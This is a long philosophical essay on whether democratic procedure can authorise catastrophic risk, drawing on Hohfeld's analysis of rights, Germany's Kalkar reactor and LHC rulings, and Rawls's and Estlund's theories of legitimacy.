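# Can a Valid Law Authorise Catastrophic Risk? The Limits of Democratic Authority

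## What it would mean for a law to authorise a catastrophic risk

Democratic authority is the moral power of a democratic body, usually an elected parliament or the voters in a referendum, to give people duties by deciding something. Nearly all philosophers who believe in this power think it has limits, but they disagree about what those limits are. One good way to look for them is to ask which dangers a government may permit. Governments let people run dams, reactors, chemical works and virus laboratories, any of which could kill bystanders, and hardly anyone thinks a parliament wrongs the public merely by permitting some danger. It is much less clear whether the same power extends to catastrophic risk, which is a chance of death or ruin on a very large scale. Such a risk is existential if humanity could never recover. Courts and voters faced this question over nuclear power in the last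 century, and legislators have faced it again over the most capable AI systems.

### The Licence Act

In a hypothetical case, the freely elected parliament of a country of 400 million people votes 60 to 40 to pass the Licence Act, which licenses a project. The project has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and will otherwise bring large benefits. Nobody bribed the members, the opposition argued its case, and parliament followed every step the constitution requires.

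A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. That figure is an average over a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does. The country holds 5% of the people exposed, so 4 million of the expected deaths fall inside its borders and 76 million outside. The other 7.6 billion people live under other governments and had no vote. Even if opinion across the country split the same way as parliament, the project would have 240 million supporters, or 3% of those whose lives are at stake.

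A parliament that would grant one such licence would presumably grant another on the same terms. If each project carries an independent 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster after n licences is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance first exceeds 50% at the 69th licence and reaches 63% at the 100th. It would be the same if 69 countries each granted one licence as if one country granted all 69.

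### Four questions under one verb

Someone who says that the Act "authorises" the project could mean any of four things:

- The Act is valid law.
- The state may enact it and enforce it.
- Citizens must comply with it, and must not obstruct the project.
- The people exposed no longer have a moral claim against being put in danger.

Validity is the easiest to establish. A law is procedurally valid if it is made by the body and through the steps that the constitution requires, whatever its content, and the Licence Act easily passes this test. This idea of validity belongs to legal positivism, the thesis that social facts, not merits, determine what the law is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* quotes the English jurist John Austin's classic formula: "The existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another." For the later positivist H. L. A. Hart, the relevant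 facts are customs among officials, who share a rule for recognising what counts as law. A historian can therefore know that Athenian law included ostracism as a punishment without knowing whether it was justified.

Positivists do not infer from a law's validity that people should obey it. Hart complained of "an enormous overvaluation" of the bare fact that a rule is valid, as if that fact settled whether anyone ought to follow it, and Joseph Raz denied that there is even a provisional duty to obey the law in a just state. Natural lawyers, by contrast, often treat morality as one source of valid law, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Validity* explains, and some of them might deny that the Licence Act is law. The Act's defenders would then have to show that it is morally justified before they could call it valid, so they could not use its validity to justify it.

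A law is legitimate if it is morally permissible to make and enforce it because of how it was made or how it can be justified. This definition draws on the philosopher David Estlund. David Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* reports his view that a state is legitimate if the process that produced its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them. The reference to justification makes room for John Rawls, who asks whether reasonable citizens could accept the terms on which the state coerces them. The sociologist Max Weber used the word differently, calling a regime legitimate when its subjects believe in it. An opinion poll could show that the Licence Act is legitimate in Weber's sense, but it would have no bearing on whether parliament may enforce the Act. Legitimacy also differs from justice. Rawls holds that institutions can be unjust and still legitimate, as the Stanford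 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) reports, so a critic could think the Act a terrible law and still grant that parliament was within its rights to pass it.

Authority is the moral power to create duties in others by making a decision. The standard illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) is a speed limit. Nobody has a duty to stay under exactly 55 miles an hour until the legislature sets that limit. Drivers then have that duty, along with a duty not to interfere with the police who enforce it. Most theorists call such duties content-independent because they depend on who issued the directive, not on its content.

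A licence requires almost nobody to do anything. Citizens may have to pay taxes that fund the inspectors, and officials have to process the paperwork, but for most people the only duty at issue is not to interfere. The test case is a protester who chains herself to the gate of the licensed site. If the Act has legitimacy without authority (a combination that Ronald Dworkin and others allow), the police may remove her, but she does no wrong by coming back the next morning.

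Authority also has a limited scope. Raz holds that an authoritative directive replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh for herself, but not necessarily all of them. A manager can settle which job an employee does today, and the employee should then stop asking whether another job would be more efficient. But the manager's directive may not replace the employee's reasons to refuse a job that is dangerous or immoral. Whether a parliament has authority over the survival of the species is the same kind of question on a far larger scale. The Act also strains an assumption that usually goes unnoticed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority, the ordinary concepts of political authority in a world of many states presuppose that other states have duties not to interfere. That duty places no burden on foreigners when the law sets a speed limit, but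 under the Act it would require the governments of 7.6 billion people to stand by while their people are put at risk.

### Why a licence is not a waiver

That leaves the moral claim of the people exposed. To authorise a risk, in the sense that matters most, is to make it morally permissible to expose people to a danger they would otherwise have a claim against. The tools for seeing why a valid licence does not do this come from Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century, whose scheme the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) sets out. Hohfeld took rights apart into four elements:

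- A has a *privilege* to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it.
- A has a *claim* that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it.
- A has a *power* if and only if A can alter her own or someone else's position under these headings.
- B has an *immunity* against A if and only if A lacks the power to alter B's position.

A licence confers a privilege, so the holder of a driving licence has no duty not to drive. A waiver, by contrast, is the exercise of a power that normally belongs to the person who holds the claim. A neighbour waives her claim against trespass when she invites someone in. The man across the street cannot waive it for her, because she has an immunity against his doing so.

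The Licence Act gives the project's operator a legal privilege. It may also take away legal claims, for instance by stopping citizens from seeking an injunction. A parliament with the right constitution has the legal power to do both, but neither by itself affects the moral claim. People can have a legal right to do something morally wrong, because legal and moral reasons belong to separate domains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rights gives the example of a shopper with a full cart who edges into the queue just ahead of a tired parent with triplets. Likewise, the operator could have no legal duty to refrain and still owe someone a moral duty to refrain. The Act removes that moral duty only if parliament has the *moral* power to waive, on behalf of 8 billion people, each person's claim against a 1% chance of death. Perhaps it does, but that needs a separate argument, because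 the validity of the statute does not establish it.

A defender of the Act might try to justify it without relying on a waiver. Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished violating a right from permissibly infringing it. A starving man who eats someone else's pie may act rightly, but he still owes the owner an apology and, if he can afford it, the price of the pie. On this model, the people exposed to the risk keep their claims, but the project's benefits outweigh them. But if the benefits are great enough to justify the infringement, the project would be just as permissible if a dictator had licensed it, so the 60 to 40 vote plays no part in the justification. The model also requires compensation only if the catastrophe happens, when nobody would be alive to pay or receive it.

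Another view is that people never had a claim against dangers that a legislature has properly licensed. Specificationists say this because they hold that every right has its exceptions built in. Thomson and Joel Feinberg objected that rights defined this way can only be the conclusions of an argument, never its premises. The objection applies here because we would have to know whether a vote is enough to license a danger before we could know what the claim covers.

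### Why procedure matters at all

Although validity settles so little, people care how a law came about, partly because they have to share one legal system and disagree about how to arrange it. Thomas Christiano, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* (2006), adds that people are biased towards their own interests and bad at judging other people's, so anyone with less say than the rest has good reason to expect a worse deal. He concludes that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can see, a principle he calls public equality, and that this requires giving them an equal say in making the law. On this view, a citizen who defies the result puts her own judgement above everyone else's and treats the others as inferiors. Peter Singer reaches a similar conclusion more directly. He argues that each person who insists on her own plan is in effect asking to be dictator,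 and that an equal vote is the fair compromise between these competing demands.

Other arguments are based on democracy's results. John Stuart Mill thought that democracy forces rulers to consider more people's interests and draws on more information. Condorcet's jury theorem makes part of this argument precise. If one of two options is correct and each voter is independently more likely than not to pick it, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, it is already about 98%. Christiano doubts that real elections meet these conditions, since voters persuade one another and whole sections of society can lack the relevant facts. This doubt is serious for the Licence Act, because nearly everyone's opinion about the 1% would trace back to the same few risk assessments, and if those were wrong, the voters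 would be wrong too.

A more modest argument from results works better in ordinary politics. Joseph Schumpeter had a low opinion of voters, but on his theory they can still vote out politicians whose failures nearly anyone can see. On this view, democracy is valuable more for correcting mistakes than for avoiding them.

### What makes catastrophic risk a hard case

The Licence Act prevents that correction whether or not a disaster follows. A disaster would leave no electorate, and without one the government that took the gamble faces voters with the benefits delivered and a clean record. That record is weak evidence of safety. Fifty safe projects in a row would occur 61% of the time if the true risk were 1% each, and 95% of the time if it were 0.1%, so even a run that long would barely help voters tell the two risks apart. A later parliament can repeal most bad laws and make some amends,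 but it may not get the chance with this one.

The 1% figure is illustrative. We have no record of past extinctions from which to estimate such a number, and small differences in it change the decision a great deal.

| Chance of disaster per licence | Expected deaths from one licence | Licences until disaster is likelier than not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 693 |
| 1% | 80 million | 69 |
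| 5% | 400 million | 14 |

Two members of parliament with identical values could vote on opposite sides because one believes the top row and the other believes the bottom row. Christiano proposes that citizens choose society's aims and leave the means to experts. That division of labour works badly when the experts disagree and the technical estimate decides almost everything. Equal respect is a good reason to let a vote settle what to do, but the vote does not change the probability of a catastrophe.

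Finally, public equality explains why people who had an equal say owe it to one another to comply, but it does not obviously apply to the 95% who had no say.

### A simple yes and a simple no

None of this refutes the view that the vote was enough. The best case for that view starts from the fact that refusing the licence is also a decision, and it also denies people something they want. If the benefits included saving more than about 81 million lives, a plain count of expected lives among those now living would favour the project. People disagree about whether to take the risk, and they must either grant the licence or refuse it. Majority rule is neutral between those options, whereas a unanimity rule would let anyone who prefers the status quo block the project. The 40% made their arguments and lost. If they now blockade the site, they claim a veto that they would deny to everybody else.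 Every government imposes risks on people who did not individually agree to them, and if a fair vote could never make that permissible, no government could permissibly build a road. This is a strong argument that citizens should accept the result. But it answers the moral claim of the people exposed to the risk only if an equal say in the vote can substitute for each person's own waiver of that claim.

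The simple no begins with that claim, which belongs to each person separately. A parliament can have only the power over it that people were able to hand over. For John Locke, consent sets the outer limit of political power, and it cannot empower any authority "to destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" its subjects. No single citizen may impose a one-in-a-hundred risk of death on a stranger for the sake of a benefit, and 240 million citizens who each lack that power do not acquire it by combining. Christiano's account of the limits of democratic authority helps to separate a weaker and a stronger version of the simple no. On the weaker version, the protester at the gate owes her fellow citizens compliance, but her duty to the people in danger outweighs it, much as a duty not to join in an unjust war might. On the stronger version, the vote never gave her a duty to comply.

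Defenders of the Act can answer that Locke meant deliberate destruction, whereas the Act's sponsors hope that everyone will live. They can also point to roads, where drivers endanger strangers who never waived any right. An opponent of the Act can reply that road users mostly impose on one another the same small risks they bear, and that voters can see the rate of road deaths and do something about it. But an opponent who says this concedes that a legislature may license some lethal danger without everyone's agreement, and has to say how much.

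## The Kalkar reactor: how much danger a parliament may accept

In 1978, West Germany's constitutional court had to decide how much lethal danger a legislature may license. The dispute concerned the SNR-300, a reactor at Kalkar, a small town on the lower Rhine. It was a fast breeder, meaning it would make more nuclear fuel than it used by turning a common form of uranium into plutonium. *The SNR 300 Fast Breeder in the Ups and Downs* (Marth, 1994), a history written from inside the project, lists among the project's original goals a closed fuel cycle, in which plants would separate the plutonium from spent fuel and feed it back into the reactor.

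### The farmer's suit

The Atomic Energy Act of 1959 requires a licence to build a reactor, which the authorities may grant only if the applicant takes "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". They issued the first partial construction permit for Kalkar on 18 December 1972. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the owner of a farm within a mile of the site then sued to have the licence revoked, and a local administrative court ruled against him.

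The higher administrative court in Münster was more worried. Its judges thought that producing and recycling plutonium affected public safety and civil rights so much that parliament itself had to set more concrete criteria for breeders. In August 1977 they referred the question to the Constitutional Court. According to an abstract of the Münster court's decision, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), the licensing clause violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law in so far as it allowed fast breeders. The Bundestag's *Drucksache 8/1940* records that the federal cabinet considered asking parliament for a quick amendment because of the referral. On 8 August 1978 the Constitutional Court upheld the clause as it stood.

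### How the Court reasoned

The Federal Constitutional Court accepted the Münster judges' principle but rejected their conclusion. It held that parliament need not make every important decision, since the constitution gives some to the chancellor and the president. But the legislature must decide by statute when a decision deeply affects basic rights. Whether to allow nuclear energy at all is such a decision, because it affects citizens' freedom, equality and general living conditions, so a minister could not have introduced it by decree, however safe the reactors were.

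In the Court's view, parliament had made this decision when it passed the Act, which also covered breeders. Parliament did not have to declare separately that it accepted the risks, and it bore the political responsibility for what followed. This is a generous reading of what members decided in December 1959, since by Marth's account the Karlsruhe research centre did not set up its breeder project group until April 1960.

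The Court also had to consider how safe a plant must be. The Act contains no list of safety rules, and the Münster court's referral raised the worry that this left too much to officials. The Court compared the Act's wording with two weaker standards that a legislature could have chosen. If a law refers to generally recognised technical rules, officials need only find out what most practising engineers think, and the standard lags behind new technology. A law that refers to the state of the art removes the need for general recognition. The Atomic Energy Act goes further by also referring to scientific knowledge. *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (Winter, 2013) explains that the authorities must therefore refuse a licence if science calls for a precaution that engineers cannot yet build. The Court thought fixed rules would make people less safe, because they would freeze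 protection at the level of the year they were written. It called the open wording a "dynamic protection" of fundamental rights, an idea the Federal Constitutional Court (2021) cited again in its climate order.

The Court then read into the Act a requirement that the probability of an accident be as low as possible, and lower the worse the consequences would be. German lawyers already thought about danger in roughly this way. Marburger (1981) describes legal "danger" as a combination of how likely harm is and how large it would be, so even a remote possibility of harm can, in exceptional cases, count as danger.

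Residual risk is the chance of disaster that remains after every required precaution. The Act does not permit a plant that officials expect to cause damage, but it does permit one whose safety nobody can guarantee. In the passage Winter quotes, the Court reasoned that demanding absolute safety would "misjudge human cognitive capabilities" and rule out every government licence for the use of technology. The Court set the threshold at "practical reason". The operator must guard against dangers above it, and the public must accept the uncertainties below it as "socially adequate". Citing the same page of the 1978 decision, the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) said that the last uncertainties beyond present knowledge are inescapable in a technological society and that all citizens have to bear them. Rybski notes that this doctrine is controversial but that the Court has applied it consistently.

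In Hohfeld's terms, the farmer has no legal claim against the residual risk. The Court's position is closer to the specificationist one, on which his right to life never covered that risk. It did not say that he once had a claim which parliament waived for him. The argument for this has little to do with voting, since human knowledge would have the same limits if a dictator had licensed the reactor. The vote determines who may authorise nuclear power, but the duty to bear the residual risk exists because no activity is free of risk.

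Finally, the Court held that the constitution may oblige parliament to re-examine its choice if new and unforeseen developments undermine the basis of the original policy. It also held that all organs of the state must make every effort to recognise possible dangers in time. But the Court excused parliament for not yet having studied the wider consequences of breeder reactors, including the disposal of their waste. Kalkar was only a prototype, and parliament would not have to decide about industrial use until the 1990s at the earliest.

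### Putting numbers on the scale

The Court gave no formula for the sliding scale, but a natural one holds expected deaths constant. Suppose a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year is tolerable for an accident that would kill 1,000 people. That is 0.1 expected deaths a year. For an accident that would kill all 8 billion people alive, the tolerable chance would then be 0.1 ÷ 8 billion, or about 1 in 80 billion a year.

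The Licence Act falls far short of this standard. Its 1% chance of killing everyone, spread evenly over a century, is about 1 in 10,000 a year. We just allowed that chance for an accident killing 1,000 people, but it is 8 million times the limit for one killing 8 billion.

But "lower as the harm grows" does not mean "lower in exact proportion". We can write a whole family of rules that start from the same tolerable accident. Let N be the number of people an accident would kill, and let the tolerated yearly chance be

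(1/10,000) × (1,000/N)ᵃ

where the exponent *a* sets how steeply the tolerated chance falls. Equal expected harm is the case where *a* is 1.

| Exponent *a* | Tolerated yearly chance of killing 8 billion | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 28 million | about 280 |
| 1 | 1 in 80 billion | 0.1 |
| 2 | about 1 in 640 million billion | about 0.00000001 |

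The Court's wording excludes the top row, because there the tolerated chance does not fall at all. It is compatible with every other row.

The top row is easier to defend than it looks. If the smaller accident would kill everyone in a village of 1,000, each villager runs a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. In the top row, each of the 8 billion people runs the same risk. Anyone who believes that only individual claims matter, and that they do not add up across people, has trouble explaining why the second project, which risks extinction, is worse. This is a problem for the simple no to the Licence Act, which began from each person's separate claim. Its defenders can still object to a 1% risk, but they need more than separate claims to explain why extinction calls for a stricter limit than the death of a village.

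Counting expected deaths offers one explanation, because it weights every life equally. It probably still understates what is at stake, since extinction would also leave no later generations and no survivors to make amends or change the law. These are reasons to choose an exponent above 1, but they do not establish how far above. At the bottom row, the rule becomes useless because hardly any new technology could be shown to meet it.

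Expected harm also leaves out the project's benefits. A risky technology might prevent a larger catastrophe than the one it could cause, so a limit based only on its dangers could lead to more deaths. German law mostly dealt with benefits at a different stage. Winter reports that the Federal Administrative Court did not let opponents of a plant argue in licensing disputes that the country did not need the electricity. Need was a matter for parliament, which had already decided to allow nuclear power.

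A more basic difficulty with a limit like 1 in 80 billion is that nobody can tell whether a project meets it. According to Winter, lawyers and engineers commonly held that the probability of the worst reactor accident, a core meltdown with a leak in the containment, had to be below one in a million per reactor-year. Engineers can at least try to support such a figure with failure rates for pumps and valves. But the risk from a possible mistake in the calculation is far larger than 1 in 80 billion. Suppose there is one chance in a million that the safety analysis is badly wrong, and that the yearly risk would then be 1%. This alone contributes a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million, 800 times the limit.

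### A complaint about the end of the world

The Constitutional Court later had to apply its doctrine to a claimed risk of human extinction. The complainant was a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 km from CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics. She feared that CERN's new accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, would create tiny black holes that could destroy the Earth in less than five years. She wanted Germany, one of CERN's 20 member states, to press for limiting collisions to energies that older machines had already reached.

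A chamber of the Federal Constitutional Court refused to take the case, but it said what the sliding scale requires for the gravest harms. Harm of "apocalyptic" extent from a scientific project must be practically excluded by the standards of science and technology. If there is an intelligible possibility of catastrophe that scientists discuss or cannot entirely rule out, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state itself takes part in the dangerous activity, it must stop. Purely hypothetical chains of events that raise no reasonable doubt are only residual risks.

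The complainant's fears counted as hypothetical. Even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. Most physicists rejected the assumptions behind those models. They pointed out that cosmic rays have always produced similar collisions in the atmosphere, and that neutron stars would not exist if such black holes could destroy them.

Under this standard the Licence Act would fail. A 1% chance of killing everyone is not a residual risk, and the 60 to 40 vote would not make it one, so citizens would have no duty to bear it. This is a striking result from a court that gives parliaments so much discretion. However, the chamber did not need such a strict rule to dismiss the complaint, and a limit in German constitutional law does not prove that there is a moral limit in the same place. Still, even judges who were willing to allow reactors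 saw no way to treat a serious chance of extinction as something citizens must accept as part of living in a technological society.

The rule helps much less when experts disagree about whether the chance is serious. The chamber held that the state must consider every tenable scientific view but need not act on each one, and it left the government to weigh them. If half the specialists on a new technology put the risk of extinction at 5% and the other half regard the scenario as fiction, whether the rule forbids the project depends on which half the government believes.

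### Who should judge when nobody knows

The Kalkar doctrine is most open to attack for giving parliament the most freedom when it knows least about a technology's effects. In 1978 the Court said that only the future would show whether breeder technology was useful or harmful, and that no legal criteria existed for deciding such a question. It concluded that judges should not replace the judgement of parliament and government with their own. The duty to re-examine has the same weakness, because the Court also left parliament and government to judge whether a danger had become probable enough to require action. A government that is enthusiastic about a technology will be slow to conclude that the danger has reached that point.

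The argument for leaving such decisions to parliament is that judges know no more than anyone else about the dangers. A court that overruled parliament on the safety of a breeder reactor would be backing one group of experts against another, with less technical staff than a ministry and no voters to answer to. Parliament can commission studies and revise its decisions. The 2010 chamber added that if courts had to stop every experiment whose dangers nobody had disproved, large-scale basic research would hardly be possible. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) discusses an American lawyer who takes the opposite view, that courts must step in if necessary to halt an experiment like the collider.

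The defence is right that a judge is no better than a minister at telling a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand. Judges should therefore not produce the estimate themselves, but they can still ask whether anyone competent has produced one, whether critics got a hearing, and who loses if the evidence is poor. Under German law, who loses depends on the procedure. Winter explains that in a licensing procedure the operator has to supply the information and gets no licence if it is insufficient. Before the Constitutional Court, the person exposed to the danger must first show coherently that a danger exists. When the evidence is thin, the side with the burden of proof usually loses, so the choice of who bears it can matter more than a judge's view of the physics.

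The 2010 chamber required the state to exhaust its sources of knowledge and carry out an expert risk analysis. A court can enforce that without having to settle the science itself. The Court asked less of parliament in 1978, when it accepted the lack of a study of breeder technology because Kalkar was a prototype. That excuse is reasonable if a trial can fail without ruining the country, but it would not work for the Licence Act, where the first trial might kill everyone.

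### What happened to the reactor

The political argument continued after the ruling. Four months later, on 14 December 1978, the agenda of the Bundestag's *125. Sitzung* (1978) included motions on the Kalkar reactor and on a commission of inquiry. Winter reports that a parliamentary inquiry of 1979 successfully recommended putting off the choice between ordinary nuclear power and a full plutonium cycle. The builders finished the reactor in 1985. By then the governing party in North Rhine-Westphalia was turning against nuclear power, and the state never issued the operating licence the reactor needed to start. The project ended in March 1991, and Marth, who plainly regretted this, calls the plant "a failed investment monument".

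Kalkar's permits had survived the courts, but elected politicians changed their minds and stopped the project. For the Court's defenders, this is how political responsibility ought to work. It worked partly because the completed reactor had no fuel burning in it, so the danger had not yet begun and the decision could wait for the next election.

The line between the risks operators must prevent and those citizens must bear also moved. Before 1986, experts considered a core meltdown with a failed containment so improbable that it counted as residual risk. After the Chernobyl disaster, Winter writes, they accepted that it was more likely than they had assumed, and they planned for a controlled release of radioactivity to keep the containment from exploding. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that operators also had to take precautions against terrorism.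 Until these changes, people living near the plants had borne risks that were treated as inescapable but turned out to be partly avoidable.

Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk?*, argues that the Court left room for such corrections in 1978. It had described knowledge from experience as only approximate, and open to correction by each new experience. The largest correction followed the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011. Months earlier, parliament had extended the operating lives of German reactors by an average of 12 years. It now reversed that decision by 513 votes to 79. The new law ended eight plants' right to produce power that August and set closing dates for the rest, the last at the end of 2022.

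After the Fukushima accident, a government-appointed Ethics Commission said that the risks of German reactors had not changed, but people's perception of them had. The accident had happened in a technically advanced country, through events that the plant's designers had not planned for, and weeks later nobody could say how far the damage would extend. Meanwhile, the Reactor Safety Commission found German plants highly robust. Kersten points out that parliament used both reports, the first to justify leaving nuclear power and the second to justify accepting the residual risk for the ten years it would take to leave.

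The power companies complained that it was irrational to reverse a decision without new evidence of danger. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) required better provision for some of the companies' losses but upheld most of the rest of the law. The judges held that permitting a high-risk technology is first of all a political decision, and that parliament may let it depend on how far society accepts the technology. An event that changes only public awareness can count in that decision when a disaster is extremely unlikely but would be enormous.

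This changes the justification for making citizens bear residual risk. In 1978 the justification was that nobody could eliminate it. But parliament could eliminate the risk from German reactors by closing them, and in 2011 it decided to do so. The risk therefore resulted from parliament's choice to use nuclear power, and citizens had to bear it only as long as parliament stood by that choice. German voters were alive to reconsider it because the disasters that changed their minds happened in Ukraine and Japan.

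## A law licensing a risk to everyone, tested by what reasonable people could accept

A German citizen who disagreed with parliament's choice to keep reactors running could ask why that choice should bind her. John Rawls and David Estlund both answer that political power must be justifiable in terms that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy, which is called the acceptability requirement. Both also think that an unjust law can be legitimate, within limits, if the right procedure produced it. The Licence Act could therefore be illegitimate either because parliament is the wrong kind of body to decide such a matter or because the Act is so bad that no procedure could make it legitimate.

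### Rawls's test of the constitution

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argues that political power is fully proper only when exercised in accordance with a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, "may reasonably be expected to endorse" in the light of principles and ideals acceptable to their common human reason. He calls this the liberal principle of legitimacy. The essentials are the basic structure of government, including the scope of majority rule, and equal basic rights such as the vote and freedom of conscience. Most statutes are not essentials, so a citizen who reasonably rejects a reactor permit has not shown that the permit is illegitimate. She would have to find a fault in the constitution or show that the permit is too unjust for a good constitution to make up for.

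Rawls allowed for that kind of injustice in his 1995 reply to Jürgen Habermas. He wrote that laws made through a legitimate procedure need not be just by a strict standard, but they cannot be "too gravely unjust", because at some point unjust results corrupt the procedure's legitimacy. He did not say where that point lies. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is slightly more definite about when citizens of a nearly just society must put up with unjust laws. The burden of injustice should fall more or less evenly on different groups over the long run and not weigh too heavily in any particular case, and nobody has to accept the loss of basic liberties.

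The country's constitution presumably passes. The Act does well on evenness, since everybody faces the same 1% chance of death and it singles out no minority. It does worst on "the long run". People who lose one vote can accept an unjust law partly because they will win other votes, and their opponents will then have to accept laws they dislike. This gives them much less reason to tolerate a law that might end voting altogether, because it depends on there being later votes. Rawls did not discuss such a law, but this is probably the best reason, in his own terms, for calling the Act too gravely unjust.

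An opponent could also argue that the Act directly affects constitutional essentials, because Rawls's basic liberties include the integrity of the person. But a dam endangers people's bodies too, so this argument needs a threshold of risk, which the principle of legitimacy does not supply. Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be, might help to set one, but it is a device for identifying justice rather than legitimacy.

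### Estlund's route from acceptability to democracy

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, begins with the old complaint that nobody would vote on how to treat a dangerous illness, so there is no reason to vote on laws that are equally a matter of life and death. Estlund grants that some people know better than others what a state should do. But a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government. He calls the step from knowing better to having a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy".

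In his version of the acceptability requirement, a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He prefers "qualified" to "reasonable" because people who were reasonable in the everyday sense disagreed about racial equality until recently, and he sees no need to satisfy racists. He also does not want to give the crazy or the vicious a veto. He offers no complete list of what disqualifies a view.

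In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, Estlund (2011) says that any possible qualified objection defeats a justification, even one that nobody currently holds. In *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, Lister (2010) points out that the requirement of acceptability also covers every claim used in the justification, including factual ones. Supporters of the Licence Act would have to rely on the figure of 1%. If a reasonable person could think that the true risk is 5%, their justification is open to objection even if everyone agrees about values.

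This strictness rules out government by experts. John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes. Estlund replies that the educated have often been disproportionately white, male and wealthy, and that correcting for these traits might leave other biases that nobody has noticed. This suspicion may be mistaken, but it is neither immoral nor irrational, so it counts as a qualified objection. Estlund (2009), in *Reply to Commentators*, adds that without this objection he would have no good reply to a literacy test for voters that had no measurable racial effect. A panel of specialists deciding on the Licence Act would face a similar suspicion, because people who are relaxed about a technology's dangers may be more likely to spend their careers on it.

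Hall (2024), in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, tries to get around this by removing the votes of clearly ignorant people instead of giving experts more votes. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that some people are ignorant. That may be true, but somebody would still have to write and mark the test, which brings back the worry about literacy tests. It is also hard to say what a voter must know about a disaster that has never occurred.

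Even if experts may not rule, Estlund argues, fairness alone does not justify democracy. Flipping a coin is also fair, since no one can influence the result, and it costs far less than an election. Hardly anyone would accept a coin flip as a way of deciding on the Licence Act, so people must value something else about voting. Estlund thinks they expect it to produce better decisions than chance would.

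Estlund's theory, epistemic proceduralism, is that democratic laws are legitimate and have authority because the procedure behind them tends to get things right. Democracy has to do better than chance, and better than any other procedure that all qualified points of view can accept, but it need not be the most accurate procedure available. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he makes this more concrete by listing "primary bads", disasters that any reasonable person wants to avoid: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. He takes a procedure's success in avoiding these as some evidence that it is competent in other matters.

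Estlund compares a democratic law to a jury's verdict. A jailer must not free a prisoner because he thinks the jury was wrong, and a vigilante must not punish someone the jury acquitted. These duties hold even when the verdict is mistaken, because trials are fairly reliable. They would disappear if courts convicted people at random.

The theory still has to explain how people who never consented can have a duty to obey. Consent theorists agree that consent can be void, for instance when someone gives it under duress. Estlund asks why a refusal cannot be void as well. In an example that Lister recounts, a flight attendant gives orders after a crash so that the passengers can help the injured, and a man called Joe refuses to follow her. Joe ought to agree, so his refusal does not release him. Estlund calls this normative consent, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

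1. Consenting to an authority puts a person under it.
2. If it would be wrong to refuse, the refusal is void, and the person is under the authority as if she had consented.
3. Someone who never had the chance to refuse is in the same position, because a refusal would have made no difference.
4. It would be wrong to refuse the authority of a democracy that makes decisions well enough.
5. The citizens of such a democracy are therefore under its authority, whether they consented or not.

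### Is parliament any good at unprecedented dangers?

Wars, famines and epidemics have happened many times, so legislators can study them, and even voters with no training know what a famine looks like. The Licence Act concerns a disaster that has never happened, so success with the primary bads may be weak evidence that parliament can judge it.

Some of the competence carries over. Estlund expects most of democracy's intelligence to come from discussion, and members of parliament can ask who produced the 1% figure, who paid for the work and whether anyone tried to disprove it. These questions are as useful for a new danger as for an old one. But discussion can only spread knowledge that somebody already has. Estlund rejects Condorcet's jury theorem partly because voters who share a mistaken outlook can easily do worse than chance. People whose society has survived every previous technology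 may well have such an outlook, and so may people raised on films about the end of the world.

Defenders of parliament might reply that it only has to beat chance over the whole run of its decisions. Estlund says in *Reply to Commentators* that this score should weight decisions by their importance, so a blind spot on one very important decision could outweigh the rest. Suppose a parliament makes 1,000 ordinary decisions and gets 70% of them right, and each mistake kills 1,000 people. A coin would get 50% right, so parliament saves 200,000 more lives than the coin would. Now suppose parliament must also decide on the Licence Act, and the right decision is to refuse it because granting the licence would cause 80 million expected deaths. If parliament is one percentage point likelier than the coin to grant it, that adds 800,000 expected deaths, four times the number of lives it saved on everything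 else. If it is one point less likely, that prevents 800,000 expected deaths. Parliament's weighted score therefore depends almost entirely on the kind of decision we have the least evidence about.

Hall argues that democracies do no better than a coin toss even in ordinary politics. If reasonable people hold very different fundamental beliefs, he says, they will find different reasons convincing, and discussion gives them no way to choose between these reasons. This objection is weaker for the Licence Act than for most laws, because almost everybody agrees that human extinction would be terrible and the main dispute is about how likely it is. Still, Estlund himself is not sure whether reasonable people could deny that democratic politics beats random selection. He adds that his theory is aspirational, meaning that it describes what democracy could achieve if voters cared more about the common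 good. That is a fair answer to complaints about selfish voters, but it does not help much here, because even very public-spirited voters could lack evidence about a new danger.

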